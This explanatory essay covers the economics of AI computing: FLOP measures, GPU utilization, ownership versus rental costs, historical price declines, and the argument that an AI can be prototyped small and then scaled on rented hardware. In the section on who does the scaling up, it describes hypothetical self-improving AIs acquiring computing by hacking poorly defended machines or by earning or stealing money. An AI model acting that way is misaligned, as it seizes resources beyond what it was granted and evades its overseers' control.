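# The falling cost of computing power, and whether AI can be built small and then run on rented hardware

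## What does a unit of computing power cost, and how is it measured?

Computing power is a machine's capacity to do arithmetic, and its price has fallen for most of the history of the digital computer. That price matters for artificial intelligence because developers make modern AI systems largely by calculation. A program processes large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the system's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the system does its task well. The largest of these calculations use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few organisations own that many chips, but some of them rent theirs out. An old argument holds that a small developer could therefore work out a design on cheap hardware and rent a very large computer only briefly, for the full-scale version. Whether the developer could afford this depends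 on the cost of a given amount of computing, which includes more than the price of the chips.

### Operations, speed and number formats

The usual unit for an amount of computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Writers often confuse the two units, which are as different as kilometres and kilometres per hour. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

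A common yardstick for speed is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, released in 2022. Its speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but the circuits can be smaller and the chip has less data to move. Nvidia lists speeds of 67 teraFLOP/s (67 × 10^12 operations a second) for 32-bit numbers, 1,979 for 16-bit and 3,958 for 8-bit.

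The 16-bit and 8-bit figures are marked with an asterisk because they assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications because a fixed share of the numbers are zero. Ordinary training does not meet that condition. The *H100* page in the University of Tübingen's computing cluster documentation says to halve the starred values. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputer hardware, gives the speeds without sparsity as 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. The round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 is the 16-bit speed without sparsity. The increase from 67 to 989 teraFLOP/s comes partly from shorter numbers but mostly from circuits built to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in AI.

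Newer Nvidia chips also calculate with 4-bit numbers. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares methods for training medium-scale language models in Nvidia's 4-bit format, but leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. A buyer who budgets a very large run at a chip's 4-bit speed therefore takes a risk that they would avoid with 16-bit arithmetic.

"Speed per dollar" is therefore ambiguous, since a chip can look twice as good merely because its maker quotes its speed for a shorter number format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, avoids the problem by multiplying peak speed by the number of bits in the format. For the H100, 989 trillion × 16 and 1,979 trillion × 8 both come to about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second. However, this measure leaves out a real saving, because a developer who can move a job from 16 bits to 8 gets more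 operations for the same money.

### Peak speed and real speed

The figures so far are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if all its arithmetic circuits are always busy. Utilization is the share of the peak that a real job achieves. It is below 100% mostly because data arrive late. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, and in the time it takes to read one byte it could do about 300 operations at 16 bits. A job that does fewer operations per byte leaves circuits idle. In a large machine, the chips also wait for one another's results.

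Peak speed can be a badly misleading guide to how fast a chip runs in practice. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compares Google's chip of that name with two rivals. Nvidia's A100 had the highest peak speed, at 312 teraFLOP/s, against 275 for the TPU v4 and 250 for the IPU, a chip from the British firm Graphcore. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a machine takes to train standard models. With about the same number of chips, TPU v4 systems trained the language model BERT 1.15 times as fast as A100 systems and the image classifier ResNet 1.67 times as fast. They trained the same two models about 4.3 and 4.5 times as fast as IPU systems, although the TPU v4's peak speed was only 1.10 times the IPU's.

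Clock speed is part of the explanation for the A100. Its peak assumes a clock rate of 1,410 MHz, but Nvidia's software capped the power, which lowered the average to 1,280 MHz when Jouppi and colleagues measured it during BERT training. That brings the effective peak down to about 283 teraFLOP/s, nearly level with the TPU, and leaves memory, interconnect and software to explain the rest of the gap. The IPU had no external high-bandwidth memory. Jouppi and colleagues are Google engineers writing about Google's chip, and they compare the chips on only two benchmarks, but the benchmark times come from published MLPerf results, including Graphcore's own.

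Utilization also changes with software, even on the same hardware. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report tests that trained a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilization rose from 34% to 54% at 16 bits and from 29.5% to 39.5% at 8 bits. By December, training at 8 bits was less than 50% faster than at 16 bits, although its peak speed is twice as high. Meta reached 41% when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s, and Jouppi and colleagues report an average of about 60% for a large language model on TPU v4. For a large run on H100s, 40% is a sensible working figure.

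FLOP are a better unit for training a model than for running one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost because anyone who holds the trained parameters can copy them without training again. Running an AI model is a recurring cost because every answer takes more computing. Within limits, developers can use more computing at one stage to need less at the other. *GATE* assumes, from earlier estimates, that using ten to a hundred times more computing to run a model can replace a roughly tenfold increase in training.

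A model answering a user produces one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read parameters from memory, so memory and the links between chips often matter more than arithmetic. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the hourly cost of owning a GB200, a later Nvidia chip, at 1.6 times that of an H100. Yet GB200s ran DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about a seventh of the H100's cost per token when each user received 54 tokens a second, and at about a twentieth when each received 100. Because the ratio changed with the speed of delivery, a single price per FLOP could not have predicted both results.

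### Chip, system, ownership and rent

People most often quote the price of the bare chip. Most of Nvidia's data-center chips have no public list price, so Epoch AI works from reported transactions and executives' statements, and puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. *GATE* calculates that an H100 bought for $30,000 provides about 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. This figure assumes the chip runs at peak speed and leaves out the cost of the hardware it plugs into.

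A working system also needs servers, networking and storage. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that a complete eight-chip Nvidia server costs about 1.64 times as much per chip as the chip alone. Linking servers into a cluster multiplies the cost by about another 1.23, bringing the total to roughly twice the price of the bare chip. Patel and Nishball's figures for a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) in August 2025 are lower. They put an H100 server at $190,000, or $250,000 with networking, storage and other items, which is about $31,000 per GPU. The server alone works out at under $24,000 per GPU, less than Epoch AI's price for the chip by itself. The two sets of figures evidently describe different buyers, so applying ratios from one to prices from the other would give unreliable results.

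The hourly cost of owning hardware is its purchase price spread over its useful life, plus power and upkeep. It depends heavily on how fast the hardware loses value. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware depreciates as quickly as newer chips improve, which in their formula means it loses about 32% of its value in a year. For a system worth $31,250 per GPU, that is $1.15 for each hour of the year. Epoch AI, in a 2026 model of a large data center, instead charges 24% of the purchase price of servers and networks each year, including a return on capital, which brings the same system to $0.86 an hour. Electricity adds little. At Epoch AI's 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 14% for cooling and other overheads, an H100 drawing its full 700 watts uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, though the rest of the server needs power too.

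The building, staff and maintenance add to this cost. Patel and Nishball use $1.42 per GPU-hour, excluding any profit for a landlord, and SemiAnalysis put the figure at $1.17 for a large hyperscaler in July 2026. These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. In Epoch AI's model, the facility costs about $8.5 billion a year to own, but $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

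Buying a machine can cost far more than using it for a limited time. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run, after which the chips did other work, used up $40 million of hardware value and energy.

Rent is the price per GPU-hour of using someone else's machine. It covers the owner's costs and profit, and it rises when chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. That is about twice the hyperscaler's cost of ownership in July 2026. Across many training runs, Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud rental prices were on average about double those based on owners' costs.

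### Inflation and rates of growth

Comparing prices across years requires a correction for inflation, because a dollar bought more in 2023 than in 2025. Epoch AI restates all spending in late-2025 dollars using the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases. An H100 cost $30,000 in early 2023, or about $32,500 in late-2025 dollars. Its price drop to $26,000 is therefore 13% before the correction and 20% after it. Across all the AI chips in Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar grew 45% a year before the correction and 49% after it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 2024 dollars instead. The choice of base year doesn't affect the growth rate, because it changes every value by the same proportion. The Our World in Data series covers only purchase prices, not electricity or cooling.

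Some authors report growth per year and others report a doubling time. If performance per dollar multiplies by g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by g^t. Setting g^t equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

years to double = ln 2 / ln g

and, in the same way, years to a tenfold gain = ln 10 / ln g. Growth of 49% a year means g = 1.49, hence a doubling in 1.7 years and a tenfold gain in 5.8. With g = 1.4 the times are 2.1 and 6.8 years. The difference looks slight but compounds: over ten years the faster rate gives a 54-fold gain and the slower one 29-fold. Growth of 49% in performance per dollar also does not mean that prices fall by 49%. The price of a fixed speed falls to 1/1.49 of its former level, a drop of 33% a year.

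### The cost of 10^24 and 10^26 operations

With these pieces, anyone can estimate the computing bill for a training run:

cost = FLOP needed × price per GPU-hour / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600 seconds)

An H100 with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilization, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, therefore takes about 694,000 GPU-hours. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, that costs about $1.6 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as many hours and costs about $163 million.

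The cost of computing depends considerably on both utilization and rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour in mid-October 2026, well above the transaction index's $2.74. The table gives the cost of 10^24 FLOP at those two rents, at the March rent and at Patel and Nishball's cost of ownership. For each, it uses the utilization they report at the start and end of 2024 and the working figure of 40%. The cost of 10^26 FLOP is 100 times as much.

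| Utilization | $1.42 an hour (owner's cost) | $2.35 an hour | $2.74 an hour | $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | $1.16 million | $1.92 million | $2.24 million | $2.88 million |
| 40% | $0.99 million | $1.63 million | $1.90 million | $2.45 million |
| 54% | $0.73 million | $1.21 million | $1.41 million | $1.82 million |

The highest cost in the table is four times the lowest, for the same chip and the same number of operations. The number format can matter just as much. GPT-3's training run would cost about $514,000 by the formula, at 40% utilization and a rent of $2.35 an hour. Patel and Nishball estimate $162,000. Using their rent of $1.42 an hour lowers the formula's result to $311,000. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from their use of 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed.

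In the formula, time affects cost only through GPU-hours, so 10^24 FLOP would cost the same on ten H100s over almost eight years as on a thousand over 29 days, provided that utilization doesn't fall as GPUs are added. In Patel and Nishball's tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 8 bits, utilization fell only slightly, from 38.1% on 64 GPUs to 35.5% on 2,048. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in 29 days would require 100,000 H100s running at once.

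## What is the argument for building a small prototype and then renting a large computer?

A developer who needs 100,000 chips for only a month has good reason to rent them. The old argument for designing small and then renting, or seed-then-rent for short, is that the developer can also do all the earlier work on cheap hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, included a version of it in a plan he published in 2000. Other writers have since made parts of the economic case, mostly while arguing about something else.

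### Yudkowsky's three cases

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described how a small group might create an intelligence greater than any human's, which is what he meant by "the Singularity". He announced the plan on 1 January 2000, with a target date of 2010. By the last revision, in April 2001, he considered much of the text obsolete, and he later said the same of everything he had written up to 2002.

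The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again, until it surpasses human ability. Yudkowsky coined the term, according to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, and had already used it as a chapter title in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), the design the plan relied on. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced new ideas in game-playing and chip design. In a true seed AI, programmers would explain every part of the system, including the reasoning behind its design, in a form the program could understand and change. "Seed" refers to the capacity for self-improvement, and a seed AI need not be small.

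Hardware becomes an issue near the end of the plan. Suppose the researchers have a version that rewrites itself and shows flashes of intelligence, but has clearly reached the limit of the machines they own. Yudkowsky gives three cases:

- The researchers already own adequate hardware, and there is no problem.
- They can rent it "for a few days and a couple of million bucks", and they quietly do so.
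- Adequate hardware isn't available. They try the best machine they can get, and when that fails they go back to research until a significantly better supercomputer appears.

Yudkowsky assumes, for the sake of discussion, that the researchers find adequate hardware, and he does not argue that renting is the most likely of these options. The rental is short because he expects the AI to pass quickly from well below human ability to well above it, and then to take over the project. An AI near human intelligence should be able to make its own design more efficient, which makes it more intelligent on the same machine and so better at the next redesign.

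He also expected the early work to be cheap. About $100,000 would start the project, and $300,000 would keep it going for at least three years with two programmers. A $2 million rental would cost nearly seven times as much as those three years. But he was less confident about the rental. He was not sure that an institute with about $10 million could easily get supercomputer time, and he thought it would definitely succeed only with $100 million to $1 billion.

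Although the prototype needed little hardware, the project would take a lot of labour. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to write. He wanted volunteers to develop the core software in the open, and a commercial AI industry to grow up around it and contribute improvements.

Yudkowsky's earlier idea was to run the program on computers all over the internet. He dropped it in favor of renting, largely because it would attract public opposition and regulation. He did not take a rental market for granted. Supercomputers increasingly consisted of thousands of Pentium processors wired together, so their cost depended on a healthy market for desktop chips. He wanted his supporters to encourage software that used enormous amounts of computing power, so that other people would build very large machines and rent them out.

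His price was plausible for the time. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) mentions an $85 million IBM supercomputer that the US Department of Energy had ordered for delivery in 2000. Spread over three years, the purchase price comes to about $78,000 a day, so $2 million would have covered almost four weeks, not counting electricity, staff and the owner's profit. At the March 2026 rate of $2.35 an hour, $2 million rents about 851,000 H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times the training run of GPT-3. To finish in five days, the renter would need about 7,100 H100s.

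### Fixed budgets and idle machines

If no adequate machine is available, the length of the wait depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. In a postscript of August 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that guesses about when superintelligence will arrive should be based on how much computing one can buy for a fixed sum, say, $100 million adjusted for inflation. IBM was planning a computer, Blue Gene, that would reach more than 10^15 operations a second by using a great many processors rather than much faster ones. If builders can add speed that way, the speed of a single processor is a poor guide to what a project can do.

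Bostrom forecast that AI researchers would get machines of a given power up to ten years after the world's best supercomputers had reached it, depending on funding. Renting might shorten that delay, though he did not suggest renting.

He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1997 described how AI researchers moved to cheaper machines as their funding shrank. They had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. By the 1990s many of them worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Computing power per dollar rose about as fast as the budgets fell, so AI programs gained little from cheaper computing and ran at about a million instructions a second for several decades.

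Alexey Turchin's *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, from about 2018, makes the most direct economic case for renting. Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, points out that cloud customers pay only for the time they use, while owners also pay for the hours when the machine is idle. He estimates that an owned computer is out of date after about twenty experiments of two months each. A larger machine finishes each experiment sooner, which saves on salaries.

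Renting makes that extra speed cheap because the renter pays by the GPU-hour, and spreading the work across more chips doesn't increase the total GPU-hours as long as utilization doesn't fall. An owner who wanted the answer a thousand times sooner would have to buy a thousand times as many chips.

Turchin concluded that hardware was no longer the obstacle. He took 10^16 operations a second as a cautious, low estimate of what human-level performance requires, and calculated that five Nvidia DGX-2 computers, at a total of $2 million, would provide it. Individual researchers could get similar power from the cloud. So Yudkowsky's "couple of million bucks" would now buy the machine outright. However, this estimate covers only running a mind, and training takes much more computing. A computer doing 10^16 FLOP/s would need about a year to train GPT-3 at constant peak speed, and about two and a half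 years at 40% utilization. Turchin acknowledges that even a correct model of a human mind would need extensive education.

### Who does the scaling up?

In Yudkowsky's plan, people rent the computer and the program then improves itself. He returned to the idea in late 2008, while debating the economist Robin Hanson online about how quickly an AI could increase its own abilities. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. The AI then gets far more computing power, perhaps by breaking into badly defended machines or by finding paid work in such demand that half of its rented computers cover the rent for all of them. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power makes it improve only ten times as fast. The fifty years of work would still take only five, and every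 later improvement would also run on the larger machine.

He limits the claim to an AI that is already improving itself. He thinks a crude program would gain little from a bigger computer, and that better software almost certainly matters much more than better hardware.

In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader asked why a project would not already be using a lot of extra hardware if it were cheap and useful. Another reader replied that an AI might earn or steal the money for hardware its makers could never afford, but that this would apply to "9 men in a basement" and not to a government programme. The same reader suggested that a program might suddenly become able to use resources that had not helped it before, but added that this sudden change would itself need explaining. The objection seems right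 for any developer with money, who would scale up step by step, but it is weaker for the poor developers that seed-then-rent is meant to help.

The self-improving version of the argument still has defenders, but their case no longer depends on renting a large computer. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems that can fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, using a fixed amount of computing power. Forethought treats that limit on computing power as one of two main obstacles to such rapid progress.

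Today, a developer can start with small models and then rent a large computer without relying on the AI to improve itself. The developer chooses a recipe, which consists of a model design, training data and training settings, and uses it to train several small models. If error falls in a regular way as the amount of computing increases, the developer can fit a scaling law to the results and predict the error of a much larger model. The developer then rents chips and trains the larger model with the same recipe.

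Yudkowsky's researchers would have rented computers to run a program that already worked, whereas the developer of a large language model rents them to create the model, which does not exist until the final training run has produced its parameters. The modern developer can work out the bill in advance from the number of operations, but nobody knew how much computing a seed AI would need. A training run that does somewhat worse than predicted still produces a usable model, while the makers of a seed AI that stalled would have to go back to research.

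### The four premises

Both versions of the argument rest on the same four claims:

1. A small prototype shows whether the full-scale system will work.
2. The project needs large hardware only briefly.
3. The project can rent that hardware at a price near the owner's cost.
4. That price keeps falling.

If small prototypes are a poor guide, the developer must pay for a full-scale run to find out whether the design works. When each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the developer should expect to pay for 1/q attempts. With a one-in-four chance and runs of 10^24 FLOP that cost $1.6 million each, the expected total is about $6.5 million. Prototypes may be a poor guide because, as Turchin argues, some experiments are impossible on small computers. Yudkowsky's plan gives another reason for doubt. He meant to add features at the final stage that would have been too slow for ordinary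 users or would have needed a supercomputer, so the full system would have been more than the prototype on a bigger machine.

Developers may also need hardware for a long time, because they run many experiments before the final training run and then need chips to serve users. A project that keeps rented machines busy for years pays the provider's profit on every hour, so buying would probably be cheaper. The small developer would then face the large capital cost that renting was supposed to avoid.

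For a short job, renting can be cheaper than buying even if the rent is well above the owner's cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run used up only a twentieth of what its hardware cost to buy. Renting for that one run at double the owner's cost would have come to about $80 million, a tenth of the purchase price.

Availability is a harder condition, because the price per GPU-hour doesn't matter if nobody will lease enough connected chips at once. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought of computing as a uniform commodity that anyone could buy by the second. Another replied that the most advanced computing often requires custom hardware.

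A developer who can pay today's rent does not need the price to fall. The falling price matters to those who cannot, because they have to wait. If the computing available per dollar of rent multiplies by g each year, then

years to wait = ln (cost now / budget) / ln g

A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $163 million at the March 2026 rent. A project with $2 million would have to wait 11 years to afford it at g = 1.49, the growth rate that Epoch AI found for AI chips' performance per dollar, or 13 years at g = 1.4. If rents stopped falling, only algorithmic progress, which lowers the number of operations needed, could make the run affordable. By his own reckoning, Yudkowsky could not have waited that long, because he wanted a seed AI by 2010 to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology.

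History offers some support for waiting. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that speech recognition, video processing and real-time 3D graphics each needed the most powerful computers for only a few years. But those are fixed tasks, and a developer's goal may keep changing.

### Two meanings of "affordable"

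AI hardware is affordable, in one sense, if a developer can pay for enough of it to reach a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-3's. That cost falls whenever chips get cheaper or methods improve, regardless of what anyone else is building. This was the sense that mattered for a seed AI, which needed enough computing power to keep improving itself, even if other people had larger machines.

"Affordable" can also mean that a developer can keep up with the best-funded competitors. The amount of computing this requires can grow each year, because the leaders can spend more and also benefit from cheaper chips. If the FLOP used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of f each year, and price-performance improves by a factor of g, the cost of matching those runs changes by a factor of f/g, so it falls only when f is smaller than g.

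For some years f was far larger. Turchin cites a 2018 analysis in which OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, almost an elevenfold increase each year. Even if price-performance had grown by 49% a year, the cost of matching the largest run would have risen about sevenfold each year. Turchin attributes part of this growth to larger research budgets. He also cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who credited recent progress to AI research moving from universities into companies, which could combine existing ideas and apply brute force.

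The same developer can therefore get opposite answers under the two meanings. At 40% utilization and the March 2026 rent, $2 million pays for almost four training runs the size of GPT-3's, but only about 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run.

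## How fast did computing get cheaper before AI chips?

Anyone who waits for cheaper hardware is assuming that an old trend will continue. The price of computing hardly changed in the century before 1945. From then until 2006, it fell by a fifth to a half each year, depending on the decade. Economists disagree about how much the decline slowed after 2004.

### From clerks to microprocessors

The longest price series, from Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), covers 253 devices and runs from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. No single test suits both hand calculation and modern computers, so he linked several. For early machines he used the time an addition takes. For computers built between the Second World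 War and about 1975 he used a formula that also counts memory, word length and the speed of input and output. For later ones he used benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of programs. The cost is mainly the machine's price spread over its life, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

Linking tests this way could let errors build up over such a long range. As a check, Nordhaus had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, tasks that a clerk could also do. The computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as manual calculation, close to the 4.1 × 10^11 in his linked series. The figures before 1945 are much less reliable, since estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

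By 2006 a given amount of computing cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand in 1850. Nearly all of the fall came after 1944, the year a statistical test identifies as the break in the trend. Mechanical calculators had helped only modestly. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a clerk with one of its machines worked six times as fast as one without. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds.

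Nordhaus gives rates in natural logarithms, a scale on which a doubling counts as 69%. Converted to ordinary percentages, and after inflation, they are:

| Period | Fall in price each year | Years for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 |
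| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 |

Some writers think computing gets cheaper at an accelerating rate. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, argues that each technology improves along an S-shaped curve, so a trend fitted to a few recent years misses the jump to the next technology. Its long-run curve implies that price-performance doubles in under a year, and that this doubling time keeps shrinking. Nordhaus's rates don't fit that pattern well, because the fall in cost slowed sharply in 1975–1985 and again, more mildly, after 1995.

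Other series give similar rates for the post-war period as a whole. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares four of them. One uses MIPS, or millions of instructions (the basic steps of a program) per second. MIPS per dollar has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, which is a doubling every 1.5 years. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) per dollar, which is a closer measure of AI work, grew more slowly, increasing tenfold every 7.7 years and doubling every 2.3 years.

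The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had used separate data. According to AI Impacts, two of the four series draw heavily on figures that Moravec collected. The FLOP/s estimate comes from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who used processor prices compiled by John McCallum. Nordhaus also used McCallum's data for machines up to 2003.

These figures mostly concern ordinary computers. Supercomputers cost considerably more per operation. Nordhaus estimates that IBM's Blue Horizon, listed at $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell PC. Two years of progress at the rate in the table would account for a factor of 3.4, which leaves a premium of about ten times. A developer of that era who moved from a desktop prototype to a supercomputer would have needed far more operations and paid much more for each one.

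### What Moore's law measures

Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip, though people often use the name to mean that computing gets cheaper. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that this number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed that to every two years. People also often cite a doubling time of 18 months. In 1997 Bostrom suggested applying the name to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar instead.

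Inferring costs from transistor counts requires a further assumption. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the cost of processing each unit of silicon area by the area the transistor takes up. Each new generation of manufacturing shrank the smallest feature on a chip by 30% in both length and width, which halved the area of each transistor. The cost of processing a given area rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips. The cost of a transistor therefore roughly halved with each generation, falling 21% a year when generations came every three years, as they did until the mid-1990s, and 29% a year when they came every two.

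Both parts of this arrangement later weakened. Chipmakers last moved to larger wafers around 2002. From then until 2012, the area per transistor on Intel's chips shrank by an average of 38% per generation, rather than 50%. Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014.

For a long time, performance per dollar rose faster than the number of transistors. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply. One reason was that smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so each generation could run at a higher clock speed without overheating. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004, and clock speeds stalled. Intel then began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only programs that can divide their work into parts that run side by side.

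Transistor counts then began to grow faster than computing performance. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with four tests from SPEC, a non-profit that sets processor benchmarks. Performance on all four took more than two years to double.

Prices also include profit. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially in the 1990s, so better technology was not the only reason prices fell. Shrinking markups can lower prices only until the profit margin runs out. A computer's price also covers parts that do no computing. By late 2005, according to Nordhaus, an $809 Dell desktop contained a processor priced at $218.

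The cost of running large models also depends on energy efficiency and memory prices, and improvement in both slowed. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* reports that performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but only every 2.5 years by 2015. The price of memory chips fell tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2020, though the decline was much slower after 2010.

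### How much did the fall slow after 2004?

The US government's price index for microprocessors fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, which suggests that prices had almost stopped falling. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argues that the index's method had stopped working. The index compares the price of the same chip at two dates. Intel used to cut the listed price of every chip within a year of its release, but it did so for only about a fifth of the chips it introduced after 2009. The index therefore showed little change, even though new chips offered much more for the money.

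Byrne and his co-authors therefore compared different chips at equal performance. They matched Intel's list prices for 177 desktop processors from 2000 to 2013 with the chips' SPEC performance scores. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted an equation that predicts a chip's price from its performance, with an extra term for the second year that measures how much the price changed at a given level of performance. They used only prices from each chip's first year, in case Intel was giving unlisted discounts on older models. By this measure, prices fell 42% a year in 2000–2004, 46% in 2004–2009 and 42% in 2009–2013, with no overall slowdown.

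Flamm disputes this. He thinks the steady fall probably appears because the equation omits features that affect what a chip costs to make. His own index, based on detailed chip features, shows the fall slowing markedly, as do the prices of memory chips and of chips made under contract. When Byrne and colleagues replaced performance with such features, they too got a much slower fall, of 14% a year for 2009–2013. They rejected that result because it implied that chips had stopped getting better, while the SPEC scores kept rising.

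Even if the 42% is correct, it overstates the gain for AI, because it tracks the price of a single chip of fixed performance. Faster chips cost disproportionately more in these data. In most of the later years, a chip with 10% more performance cost roughly 28% more. As new models arrive, a given level of performance moves from the expensive end of the range to the cheap end, so its price drops steeply. A developer who can join many chips together cares instead about the cost per operation. The performance of new chips rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, and their average list price fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price of performance fell about 31% a year, halving every 1.9 years.

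Coyle and Hampton measure price per unit of performance directly and find a larger slowdown. They state their rates in base-10 logarithms, so a figure that looks like 9% a year is a fall of 19%. In ordinary percentages, the average price fell 36% a year in 2000–2005, 19% in 2005–2015 and 3% in 2015–2022. They date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but by their own figures the decline had already slowed after 2005. The price took 1.5 years to halve before then and 3.4 years in the following decade.

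The last average is low partly because the price rose on one of the four tests. On the test most like AI work, which runs many floating-point tasks at once, it fell 9% a year. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* also finds a slower pace. Based on data from about 2011 to 2017, the cost of computing on the cheapest hardware was on course to fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or by half every three to five years. The cost fell faster on GPUs than on ordinary processors, at about 17% a year after 2015 by Coyle and Hampton's estimate.

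### Budgets that shrank as fast as prices

Cheaper computing doesn't give a project more computing power if its budget shrinks at the same rate. According to Moravec, the price of the machines that AI researchers could afford fell a thousandfold between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s. Prices in general more than tripled over those years, so the drop was more than 3,000-fold after inflation. By Nordhaus's rates, computing became about 3,000 times cheaper between 1965 and 1988. The two changes cancelled out, so AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect.

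The budgets then stopped falling because researchers could hardly buy anything cheaper than a personal computer. These provided 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec linked this growth to machines suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

### Forecasts of brain-scale hardware

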